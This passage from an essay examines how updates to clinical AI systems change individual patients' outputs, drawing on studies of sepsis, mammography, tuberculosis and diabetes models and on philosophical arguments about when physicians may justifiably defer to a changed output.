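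Ötles and colleagues modelled their experiment on this one but made the first model less weak. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. They developed the original logistic regression with data from 1,000 patients and the updates with data from 5,000 others, reserving half of each group for choosing settings. For each original model, they produced 150 ordinary updates by resampling or reshuffling the 5,000 patients and varying how strongly training penalised large weights. They tested the models on another 2,577 patients and repeated the procedure 40 times.

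The updates' rank-based compatibility covered only part of the range that their AUROCs allowed, and very high values did not occur. Even when the researchers chose the update with the best combination of AUROC and compatibility, its compatibility averaged 0.947, meaning it misranked about one in 19 of the pairs that the earlier version had ranked correctly. If the two versions' ranking errors were independent, the expected compatibility would be much lower, equal to the new version's AUROC of about 0.84. Training directly for compatibility raised the average to 0.966.

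They also calculated the original, threshold-based score for many combinations of thresholds. With thresholds that gave reasonable accuracy, the best of 150 updates usually scored above 0.9. Its score fell below 0.5 only at extreme thresholds. A typical update would score lower than the best one, but the results suggest that 0.40 is unusual.

### Repeated retraining in young people with diabetes

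Both experiments looked at a single update. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) followed clinical models through a series of retrainings. They used four public datasets with about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, all using continuous glucose monitoring. A logistic regression classified each week as high-risk or low-risk. A week was high-risk if it had more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 milligrams per decilitre for at least three hours.

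The researchers divided each dataset into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch. They compared four policies: retraining on all past batches, retraining on the latest batch alone, retraining on a batch-sized random sample of past records, and never retraining. To see how outputs changed for the same patients, they set aside a tenth of the patients and ran each successive version of the model on those patients' records, repeating this with different random selections.

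From one version to the next, 0% to 7% of outputs flipped between high risk and low risk. These flips include both corrected errors and new ones.

A flip rate of at most 7% is fairly low, but the study's design made flips less likely. Refitting a logistic regression involves little randomness, and retraining on all past batches reuses most of the same data. When the researchers compared different models that performed about equally well, pairs of them disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of the predictions. So a vendor could change far more outputs by replacing one good model with another than by refitting the same one, even if AUROC hardly changed.

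The flips affected some groups of patients more than others. Bilionis and colleagues called a patient's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped between consecutive versions, which in this experiment meant at least one flip. By this standard, predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income households. The gaps between girls and boys (5.2% and 4.2%) and between lower and higher levels of caregiver education (5.1% and 4.4%) were smaller. Each dataset had only 99 to 181 patients, so the smaller gaps could well be due to chance. Such differences did not always show up in the AUROC, so a vendor that monitored only the AUROC could miss them.

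The researchers also tried withholding predictions for patients who were unlike any in the training data. In several datasets, many of these patients had unusually unstable predictions. But the system withheld predictions more often for younger children, even though their predictions flipped less often than older children's, so being unlike past patients explains only part of the instability.

None of this is a good argument against updating. The average AUROC was 0.64 to 0.65 with retraining on all past data and 0.59 to 0.62 with no retraining. The model that was never retrained also had larger gaps between groups in the share of high-risk weeks it detected. For caregiver education, for example, the gap was 25 percentage points without retraining and 17 with it. Retraining on only the latest batch did little to improve the AUROC (0.60 to 0.61) and made predictions less consistent than retraining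 on all past data. But all these models were weak, and a more accurate model might flip less often.

### Successive versions of commercial products

Researchers have run successive versions of several clinical AI products on the same patients, but they mostly report totals for each version. The most informative comparison is in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, where Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 mammography examinations from the Norwegian breast screening programme. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

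The newer version was better overall, with an AUROC of 0.928 compared with 0.908. Among the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, it gave a score of 10 to 689, up from 642. The score rose to 10 for 58 cancers and fell below 10 for 11, a net gain of 47. If a 10 counts as the right answer, the compatibility score for these cancers is 631/642, or 0.98.

The results differ for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the screening found no cancer. The old version gave a 10 to 90 of the 200 interval cancers and the new version to 89, but 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it. The compatibility score is therefore only 66/90, or 0.73. Both radiologists had read 20 of those 24 as negative, so the old version's score might have been the only warning. It is less clear that all of these cancers should have scored 10, since some interval cancers are not yet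 visible at screening.

The paper does not report how many scores changed among women without a cancer diagnosis. The number of 10s in this group rose from 11,231 to 11,827, so at least 596 examinations moved into or out of the top score. The true number could be many times higher. These changes matter too, because a score of 10 can lead to extra readings and unnecessary recalls.

The threshold greatly affects how often the two versions of the tuberculosis product tested in Ho Chi Minh City give different results. According to *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, the older version flagged 1,568 of the 2,708 people at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of tuberculosis cases. The newer version flagged 2,138 at the same threshold, so at least 570 people got a different result. The older version was right about 1,366 people, 253 with tuberculosis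 and 1,113 without. The newer version correctly cleared only 560 people without tuberculosis, so both versions were right about at most 813 people (253 + 560). The compatibility score was therefore at most 0.60 (813 / 1,366).

Raising the threshold to suit the newer version reduced the number of people it flagged to 1,633, only 65 more than the older version had flagged, and the compatibility score could have been as high as 0.95. Both versions caught 253 of the 280 people with tuberculosis, but the published totals do not show whether they missed the same 27. If they missed entirely different people, the update would have corrected the results of 27 patients and made those of 27 others wrong, with no change in sensitivity.

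Some updates shift the scores less. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested two other tuberculosis products on 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka. To catch 90% of cases, CAD4TB users had to lower the threshold from 62 in version 6 to 50 in version 7. For qXR, the threshold hardly changed between versions 2 and 3 (61 and 60), and users could not have guessed which product needed the adjustment.

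For the Epic sepsis model, data exist to measure how often the same patient gets a different output. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had switched to version 2. The systems kept calculating version 1's scores in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. Version 2 was a different type of model, tuned to each site's data, and it performed better at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

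However, the paper does not report how many patients one version would have flagged and the other would not. The researchers set the thresholds so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases. Both versions might have caught the same cases. But the overlap could also have been as low as 20% of all sepsis cases, and version 2 would then have missed two thirds of the patients whom version 1 caught.

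The AUROCs at least give a minimum for each product's rank-based compatibility:

| Product and versions | AUROC, old and new | Lowest possible rank-based compatibility | Known changes in individual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 | 0.908, 0.928 | 0.92 | 116 of 937 cancers moved into or out of the top score |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR 3.1 and 3.9 | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.71 | At least 570 of 2,708 at the old threshold, at least 65 at the adjusted one |
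| CAD4TB 6 and 7 | 0.823, 0.903 | 0.88 | No count |
| qXR 2 and 3 | 0.872, 0.906 | 0.89 | No count |
| Epic sepsis model 1 and 2 | 0.65–0.84, 0.82–0.92 | 0.72 at every site | No count |

More than a quarter of the interval cancers that Transpara had scored 10 lost that score, even though its minimum was 0.92. Most pairs in a screening programme consist of an obvious cancer and a clearly normal breast, and any decent version ranks them correctly. The difficult cases, where a second opinion is most useful, therefore have little influence on the overall figure.

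Some products also change often. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a product that its developer updated in months 9 and 15 of a monitoring period. The second update used a new network architecture. Diagnostic accuracy improved slightly after the first update and again after the second. Accuracy alone cannot show how many women would have received a different result.

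### Successive language models

Comparisons of language models on clinical questions are smaller, and many cover models that vendors have since replaced. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, a total of 16 changes in 36 comparisons. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and some were further away.

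Researchers have to ask the same version the same questions twice to estimate how many of these changes would have occurred without an update. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 answers (97.2%). If the thyroid chatbots had been that consistent, chance would account for about one of the 16 changes. But they were older products answering different kinds of questions, and may have been much less consistent.

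Changes in drug recommendations can be even larger. *ChatGPT Performance Deteriorated in Patients with Comorbidities When Providing Cardiological Therapeutic Consultations* compared the drugs that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, recommended for the same heart conditions. The average overlap was 0.42, measured as the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of five drugs with three in common have an overlap of 3/7, or about 0.43.

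Outside medicine, researchers have counted broken cases directly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) removes deliberate randomness from the comparison by making each model always choose its most probable next piece of text. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge search results. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 made 4.8% of the judgements worse with one prompt and 11.5% worse with another. The effect of an update on a clinical tool may therefore depend on the vendor's prompt as well as the language model. No comparable count on clinical questions appears to exist for the language models in use in late 2026.

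### When nobody knows the right answer

Both compatibility measures require a known right answer for each patient. Follow-up diagnoses provide reasonably good answers for breast screening, as do sputum tests for tuberculosis. For sepsis, the usual standard is a physician's review of the patient's record, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of encounters. Researchers instead use definitions that a computer can apply to the records, but these definitions don't all identify the same patients as having sepsis.

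In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research; 2,366 under a definition based on US hospital quality reporting; and 3,881 under one designed for public health surveillance. Version 2 of the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.89, 0.94 or 0.85, depending on the definition.

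At least 3,466 encounters therefore counted as sepsis under the first definition but not under the second. If the old version of a model raised an alert for one of these patients and the new version does not, the case is broken under the first definition but fixed under the second. The same update could therefore have quite different compatibility scores depending on the definition used.

The definitions also depend on what doctors do. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt these orders, which helps the patient meet the definition and makes the alert look correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch. Doctors saw only version 2's alerts by then, so any such effect would have favoured version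 2 in the comparison.

A hospital can count changed outputs without knowing who had sepsis. It can run the old and new models on the same patients and record how many cross the threshold in each direction, how much each patient's predicted risk changes and how often two patients swap places in the ranking. If the vendor also retrains the old model on the same data with a new random seed, the hospital can see how many patients cross the threshold without any new information.

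These counts put an upper limit on the number of new errors, though they do not separate new errors from improvements. If 7% of yes-or-no outputs flip, the update has introduced errors in at most 7% of cases. Where the correct answers are known, the number of new errors is half the difference between the number of flips and the gain in correct answers, which gives (7 − 5)/2 = 1 for update A and (25 − 5)/2 = 10 for update B. If a vendor already publishes the accuracy of both versions on the same patients, customers need only the flip rate as well to calculate the compatibility score.

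## Whether a physician should accept the new output

A hospital may know how many outputs an update changed, but a physician treating one of the affected patients still has to decide whether to act on the new one. Hatherley argues that update opacity interferes with this decision, because physicians who cannot examine why an output changed cannot tell whether the system has got better or worse. Step by step, the argument is:

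1. After an update, the system gives a different output for a patient who matches an earlier patient in every relevant respect.
2. Being newer does not guarantee that the current version is right about this patient.
3. To tell whether the change is an improvement or a degradation, the physician has to know why the output changed.
4. Update opacity prevents the physician from knowing why.
5. So the physician cannot know whether to accept the new output.

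Premise 1 is well supported, since even routine refits change some patients' outputs.

Premise 2 is true, but it is a weak reason to reject the new output, because blood tests and specialists' opinions come without a guarantee too, and physicians reasonably act on both. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm can outperform physicians only if it sometimes contradicts them. Similarly, an update can correct a system's errors only by changing some of its outputs, so a changed output is not in itself a bad sign.

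Whether premise 4 is true depends on what "why" means. Ferrario and Hatherley propose an undemanding reading, on which premise 4 is false wherever hospitals send physicians a short notice about, say, new scanners. But the notice would hardly help the physician, since knowing about the scanners does not show whether this patient's new output is right. The argument is more interesting if "why" means the reasons for the change in this patient's case. Premise 4 is then true of neural networks, and the argument depends on premise 3, which is false if there is some other way to tell improvements from degradations.

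### Disagreement with a system that gives no reasons

Physicians can face a similar difficulty without any update. If a specialist recommends one treatment and a colleague recommends another, the specialist can ask for the colleague's reasons and check them for mistakes. The specialist cannot do this when the other recommendation comes from a neural network. It is then unclear how far users should change their confidence in their own judgement because of an output whose basis they do not understand. Hatherley calls this the reconciliation problem. The idea comes from Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), which questions whether the opacity of machine learning is as important a problem as most people think.

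Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, treat such conflicts as disagreements between peers, meaning two parties who are about equally competent in the field. They ask how much weight the clinician should give to the algorithm's diagnosis. If the two are peers, a natural answer is to give their diagnoses equal weight. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one way to do this, which amounts to averaging the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each possible diagnosis.

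After an update, a physician can consider the previous version's estimate as well as their own and the current version's. Suppose the physician puts the chance of a pulmonary embolism at 30%, the current version puts it at 10%, and the previous version put it at 44% for the same findings. The average of the first two estimates is 20%, and the average of all three is 28%. In a hospital that orders a scan above 25%, whether the patient is scanned depends on whether the average includes the previous version's estimate.

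There are reasonable arguments for and against treating the old version's output as a second opinion. We don't usually count an opinion that a colleague has since abandoned as a second opinion. The two versions may also share most of their training data, so they may agree only because they make the same mistake. On the other hand, if the vendor retrained the network on the same data from a new random starting point, the old version's output deserves as much consideration as the new one's.

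The physician is also not a peer in this dispute. *The Deception of Certainty* mentions the "novice/two-expert problem", the philosopher Alvin Goldman's term for the position of a layperson who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. A cardiologist choosing between two versions of a neural network is in much the same position, despite being an expert on the heart. A novice who cannot follow the experts' arguments can still compare their track records.

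### Computational reliabilism

Some philosophers hold that a good enough track record justifies accepting an output without understanding it. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this view for computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. They start from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that a scientist may believe the result of a reliable simulation without being able to follow its steps.

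The evidence of reliability has to come from outside the simulation, and Durán and Formanek name four sources. Researchers can compare the simulation's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether a result depends on an artificial simplification in the model. They can look at which methods have worked or failed in the past, and they can draw on expert judgement.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine using an imagined system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that dose-AI's reliability justifies medical staff in believing that a dose is right. In their view, explaining how the algorithm works would not be enough, because the explanation would usually come from a second program that is itself opaque.

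They don't conclude that staff should simply give the dose. Suppose an algorithm correctly identifies a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two physicians both want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics immediately and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both may be justified in believing the algorithm's output, but this does not settle which of them is acting well.

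Computational reliabilism ties justification to the process that produced the belief, and an update replaces that process. The old version's years of successful use are at best indirect evidence about the new version, so the vendor has to repeat the comparison with real outcomes for the new version. Suppose both versions of dose-AI are reliable, but the old version recommended 80 milligrams for a patient and the new one recommends 60. The physician then has one justification for believing that 80 is the right dose and another for believing that 60 is.

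According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a system's reliability gives only defeasible reasons to use its outputs, meaning reasons that other evidence can outweigh. A conflicting output from another reliable system seems to be such evidence. So computational reliabilism supports accepting the new version's 60 milligrams by default, but a physician who knows that the old version gave 80 has some reason for doubt. How much doubt is appropriate depends on how often the new version is right when the two disagree.

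### Hatherley's reply and later responses

Hatherley objects that it is often unclear whether the physician or the system is more reliable. The answer can depend on which group of patients is used to measure reliability, such as the whole population, the local community or people with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one group. Hatherley concludes that computational reliabilism does not yet solve the reconciliation problem.

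The objection is weaker when researchers compare two versions of a model. To compare a system with physicians, they must recruit physicians, who vary in skill and work differently in a study than on a ward. Two versions of a model can process the same 10,000 patient records overnight. But the problem of choosing a group of patients remains, because a new version can be better on average across a hospital and worse for its dialysis patients.

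*Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) replies to critics that the authors' list of reliability indicators was never meant to be complete and is open to additions, such as estimates of a model's uncertainty. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) goes further towards Hatherley's position. Durán now defines reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs over "an appropriate range of cases" and accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians in South Korea and Denmark. Durán also describes justification as provisional, since the indicators that support it can change.

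These concessions make the theory more plausible but less useful to a physician with a changed output, who still needs to know which range of cases to use. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) states that for someone who believes a model's outputs, the chance of a true belief equals the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations. When a physician knows that the two versions disagree about a patient, the relevant set is the patients whose outputs changed, so the physician should use the new version's accuracy over those patients rather than over all patients.

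### What overall validation licenses

Consider again updates A and B, which both raised the number of correct yes-or-no answers from 80 to 85 in 100 patients. Update A fixed six cases and broke one, while update B fixed 15 and broke 10. When two versions give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the new one is therefore

fixed / (fixed + broken),

which is 6/7, or 86%, for update A and 15/25, or 60%, for update B. The two updates have identical overall accuracy, but a physician has much better grounds for accepting a changed output from update A.

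The same probability follows from two figures that a vendor could easily publish. Let n be the number of changed outputs and g the gain in correct answers. The number of fixed cases is then (n + g)/2, and dividing by n gives

1/2 + g/(2n).

This is more than one half as long as the new version is more accurate overall. So a physician who has to choose between the two versions, and knows nothing else relevant, should choose the one that overall validation shows to be more accurate. If that is the new version, premise 3 is false in a limited sense, because the physician can tell which output is more likely to be right without knowing why the output changed.

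Validating a new version's overall accuracy does not justify as much confidence in a changed output as in any other. If the old version is 80% accurate and the new one 85%, between 5 and 35 outputs per 100 patients could have changed. The chance that a changed output is right would be 100% if 5 changed, but only 57% if 35 did. Overall validation also does not show that physicians should prefer the new output to their own judgement. If physicians working alone would be correct for 75% of the patients whose outputs changed, they would do better to follow the new version after update A and their own judgement after update B.

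With more than two possible answers, both versions can be wrong. Suppose the model in update B chooses among several diagnoses, and the update replaces one wrong diagnosis with another in 10 patients, in addition to the 15 cases it fixes and the 10 it breaks. The new version is right in only 15 of the 35 changed cases, or 43%. That is still better than the old version, which is right in 10, but a physician would be unwise to rely on either.

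The direction of the change can matter as much as the overall rate of correct changes. Suppose that 17 of update B's 25 changed outputs are removed alerts, 14 of them correctly removed, and the other eight are new alerts, only one of them correct. A removed alert is then correct 82% of the time and a new one 13% of the time, although the overall figure is 60%. Even a 13% chance of a dangerous disease may justify a blood test, and an 82% chance that a patient is safe may not be enough to send them home.

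Published data on commercial products rarely allow this calculation. Larsen and colleagues' comparison of two Transpara versions comes close. If a top score counts as right for a cancer, then among cancers whose score moved into or out of the top category, the new version was right about 58 of 69 (84%) found at screening but only 23 of 47 (49%) diagnosed between screening rounds. But these figures cover only women who had cancer, and a radiologist reading a mammogram doesn't know whether the woman has cancer.

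### Validation without explanation

If a vendor showed that its new version was right in 86% of the cases where the output changed, among enough patients similar to the physician's own, the physician could be justified in deferring to it without any explanation of the change. Premise 3 would then be false in a way that matters in practice.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts two positions on when clinicians are justified in using an AI system's output. The Validation View requires only that the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices. The Explanation View also requires that the clinician have an explanation of why the system produced the output. Supporters of the Validation View point out that doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though their mechanism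 remains unknown after decades of research. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes the philosopher Alex London, who argues that patients suffer when the demand for explanations takes priority over careful testing.

The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it also shows why validation of the earlier model is not enough. A drug keeps the composition it had in the trial, whereas an updated model is more like a reformulated drug sold under the old brand name. Evidence about the earlier formulation supports the new one only if somebody has compared the two.

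*Epistemic authority and medical AI*, by contrast, holds that accepting AI as an authority that doctors ought to defer to would let pragmatic reasons prevail over epistemic ones (reasons that bear on what is true). This seems too strong, because a count of how often changed outputs were right is evidence that the next one is right, even though it reveals nothing about the mechanism. The evidence can still be bad, and for sepsis the 86% may depend on which definition the vendor chose.

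The argument's conclusion might still be literally true, because it says that the physician cannot *know* whether to accept the output. Many philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, and *Machine Learning and Knowledge* applies this condition to machine learning. If a different random seed would have changed a patient's output, a physician who relies on that output could easily have formed a false belief, even if the actual output is right.

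*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes settings, although the systems are often very reliable. But doctors often have to act on probabilities. A doctor who has good evidence that an output is 86% likely to be right, and no better alternative, can responsibly accept it without knowing that it is right.

### What remains open for one patient

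The 86% is an average over all patients whose outputs changed, so it may not hold for every kind of patient. Suppose a hospital tests update A on 10,000 patients and finds 600 fixed and 100 broken cases. If 100 of these 700 patients are on dialysis, with 40 fixed cases and 60 broken ones, the new version is right for only 40% of the dialysis patients whose outputs changed. For everyone else, it is right in 560 of 600 changed cases, or 93%. A physician who relied on the 86% would wrongly prefer the new version for a dialysis patient.

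This is Hatherley's point about groups, which also applies to drug trials and almost any other medical evidence. In general, physicians should use the narrowest group that resembles their patient and still contains enough people for a reliable estimate. This does not always give a single answer, since an 80-year-old woman on dialysis, for example, belongs to several groups that may have different rates. It also requires a lot of data. Six right answers out of seven give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to almost 100% for the true rate. A test on 100 patients therefore could not distinguish update A from update B.

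Estimating a rate of 86% to within about five percentage points takes around 190 changed cases. At 7 changed outputs per 100 patients, the hospital would have to test about 2,700 patients with known outcomes, and it would need a similar number of changed cases from each subgroup it wanted to check. If an update changed only 1 output in 100, the hospital would need about 19,000 patients. So the fewer outputs an update changes, the more patients the hospital must test to find out whether those changes are improvements.

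Knowing why an output changed is not always necessary, but it can help with a single patient in a way that these counts cannot. In the earlier example of a sepsis score, the weight for fever fell because a respiratory virus was causing most fevers. A physician who knows this, and whose patient has tested negative for the virus, has a good reason to doubt the lower risk. The vendor's statistics would show the problem only if someone had counted virus-negative patients separately.

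Holm also wants explanations because doctors and patients make decisions together. In an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy. The patient's doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranks this treatment above the others. Holm accepts that validation alone may sometimes justify deferring to a system but argues that shared decisions require more than that.

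An update makes such a conversation harder, especially if the patient heard a different recommendation a month ago. The doctor could honestly tell her that the new version was right in six out of seven cases where the recommendation changed. This might persuade her that the new recommendation is probably sound, but it gives her nothing to weigh against her own priorities.

### When two well-calibrated risks conflict

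Risk scores raise a further difficulty because a 20% risk of sepsis can't be right or wrong about one patient in the way a diagnosis can. If the patient develops sepsis, that doesn't show that 20% was too low. Calibration can only be judged over groups, and two versions of the model can both be well calibrated while giving the same patient very different risks.

Suppose a hospital has 400 patients and two versions of a sepsis model. The old version estimates risk from whether the patient has had recent surgery, and the new one from whether the patient's blood lactate is high. The table shows how many patients in each group of 100 develop sepsis and the risk each version gives.

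| | High lactate | Normal lactate | Risk from the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recent surgery** | 36 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 32% |
| **No recent surgery** | 34 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 18% |
| **Risk from the new version** | 35% | 15% | |

Both versions are perfectly calibrated on these patients. Of the 200 who have had surgery, 64 (32%) develop sepsis, and of the 200 with normal lactate, 30 (15%) do. The new version ranks patients better, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.59.

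Now consider a patient who has had surgery and has normal lactate. The old version gives a risk of 32% and the new one 15%, so with a threshold of 20% the update removes the alert. Among patients like this one, 28% develop sepsis, so removing the alert is a mistake. The old version is much closer for this group, even though the new one is better overall. Equal weighting would average the two risks to 23.5%, which is also too low.

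Both risks are correct for their groups, 32% for all surgical patients and 15% for all patients with normal lactate, but a physician treating a patient who belongs to both groups has to choose between them. Reporting each version's calibration separately cannot settle that choice. The hospital has to count how many of the patients whose risk fell from 32% to 15% developed sepsis. For real models with many inputs, it could group patients by how much their risk changed and compare both versions' predictions with the outcomes in each group. This would be the risk-score equivalent of testing a yes-or-no system on its changed cases.

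### Whether the new version simply supersedes the old

One might object that the old and new outputs do not need to be reconciled, because the newer version has learned from more patients. If a specialist changes their mind after reading new research, a sensible colleague does not average the old and new opinions, because the new one already takes the earlier evidence into account.

This is a good argument when the vendor has added new data to the old and retrained the model with a method that uses both well. But an update can discard what the old version had learned, and the new data may be misleading if doctors had acted on the old version's alerts. In these cases, the new version is based on different evidence, which isn't always better.

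Whether the old output still matters is something a hospital can test, by comparing the new version's accuracy when the two versions agree with its accuracy when they disagree:

| | New version right when the versions agree | New version right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Update A** | 79 of 93 (85%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| **Update B** | 70 of 75 (93%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

After update A, the new version is about equally accurate whether or not the old version agrees with it, so the old output gives a physician practically no further information. The new version can reasonably be said to have superseded the old one. After update B, the old output is quite informative. Agreement between the versions raises the chance that the new one is right from 85% to 93%, and disagreement lowers it to 60%.

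A physician can have good reason to follow the new version over the old and still become less confident in it on learning that the two disagree, even if the old version has no evidence that the new one lacks. When a small difference in training is enough to flip the output for a patient, that patient is probably a borderline case, and both versions are more likely to be wrong about borderline cases.

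### Whether it matters if physicians never see the old output

Another objection is that the argument describes a situation that hardly ever occurs, since physicians rarely see the old and new outputs side by side. The clearest exception is an update that takes effect while a patient is in hospital and changes the patient's predicted risk overnight.

A physician who sees only the new output has no disagreement to resolve. For that physician, overall validation supports about 85% confidence in the output after either update, and relying on it is not unreasonable. In this respect, the objection succeeds against Hatherley's argument, read as a description of most physicians' experience.

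However, not seeing the conflict doesn't make the new output more accurate. After update B, 25 patients in every 100 have outputs that are only 60% likely to be right, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the other 75. Only those who can run both versions, usually the vendor or the hospital, can identify these patients, so they have a responsibility that an individual physician cannot take on.

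This doesn't mean that every physician should see both outputs. Hatherley worries that the extra complexity could overload users, who might then defer to the system out of exhaustion. After update A, showing the old output would add to physicians' work and tell them almost nothing. After update B, it might be worth marking the patients whose outputs differ between versions, at least where a wrong decision could do serious harm.

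### When deference would be responsible

Before physicians defer to an updated system, someone should have tested both versions on the same recent patients, from a population like the one the physicians treat. The results should show how often the new version was right when the output changed, with separate figures for new alerts, for alerts that the new version dropped, and for any large subgroup that might fare worse. For risk scores, the results should compare the predicted risks with the outcomes of patients whose scores changed. The recorded outcomes also need to be reliable, and they may not be if doctors acted on the old version's alerts.

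How reliable the new version has to be depends on what the physician would otherwise do and how much harm a mistake would cause. A 60% chance of being right may be enough for a recommendation to repeat a blood test, but it is far too low for a mastectomy. Ideally, hospitals would know how well their physicians judge, without the system, the cases where its output changed, though few have probably measured this. As Hatherley stresses, people may still make bad decisions with a system that performs well on its own.

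The physician still has to consider the individual patient. In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma expect physicians to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality, though not to be programmers. A physician should stop deferring to the system if a laboratory value looks wrong, if the patient is unlike those in the validation study, or if the physician has important information that the system did not receive. When the patient's values should decide between treatments, even a very reliable output is only one part of the discussion.

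Hospitals should also decide in advance what happens when a physician doubts a changed output. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that conflicts between physicians and algorithms require a structured procedure, not just more information. It discusses review by a second physician, which adds an understanding of the patient's circumstances but takes time and may introduce that physician's biases. It also warns against asking patients to judge between rival authorities they cannot assess.

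If nobody has tested the changed cases, a hospital could keep the old version running for a few months and raise an alert whenever either version would. In the example of update B with 17 lost alerts, this would preserve three correct alerts and 14 false ones. That many false alerts would be acceptable for sepsis, where a missed case can be fatal and the next step may be just a blood test, but not if each alert led to surgery.

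## What updates do to decisions made with AI

A more accurate system helps patients only if physicians use its advice well, and they learned how to do that with the version before the update. Over months, a physician might notice that a system is usually right about pneumonia but raises too many alerts after surgery. Researchers call this understanding of when a system is right or wrong a mental model. A physician with a good mental model accepts the advice where the system is reliable and checks it elsewhere. Team performance, the quality of the decisions the physician makes with the system's advice, can then be better than what either could achieve alone. If an update changes where the system errs, the mental model becomes wrong, and team performance can fall even though the system is more accurate.

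### How users learn where a system errs

Users adjust their trust in an AI mainly by finding out whether its recommendations were right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment that tracked this process in 240 people. Each person did ten rounds of grammar tasks, ten of travel planning and ten of questions about images. In every round they saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned at once whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

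The researchers compared these ratings with a standard rule for learning from evidence. Suppose a user believes that a share p of the system's answers are right, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on S earlier cases. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the belief should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

If p is 80% and S is 10, one wrong answer lowers the belief to 8/11, or 73%, and one right answer raises it to 9/11, or 82%.

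After feedback, 67.3% of the ratings did not change. Those that did moved, on average, about as far as the rule prescribes. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged rating doesn't prove that the person learned nothing, since rounding can hide a change of two points. Ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was far from what the person had expected, so people seem to learn mostly from surprises.

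These ratings concerned the AI's overall accuracy. Learning which cases a system gets wrong is harder, because the user has to see enough cases of each kind and work out which feature matters. A physician who sees a system fail on an 80-year-old woman with kidney disease cannot tell from that one case whether her age, her kidney disease or something else caused the error.

### The readmission example

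Bansal and colleagues give the best-known example of an update that misleads a user. A doctor uses a system that predicts whether patients will be readmitted after discharge, and she enrols those at high risk in an expensive support programme. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then deploys a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

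Suppose, hypothetically, that the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the new version makes 20, all on elderly patients. The doctor accepts the output for elderly patients and checks it for younger ones, which catches 80% of the errors. She therefore misses 10 errors before the update and 20 after it. Her wrong decisions double even though the system makes fewer than half as many errors. She also spends time checking the 800 outputs for younger patients, which no longer contain any errors.

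After the update, a colleague who accepts every output makes 20 wrong decisions instead of 50, so the doctor who had learned the system's weaknesses now does no better than a colleague who hadn't. If she knew that the errors had moved to elderly patients, she could check those patients instead and would miss only four errors.

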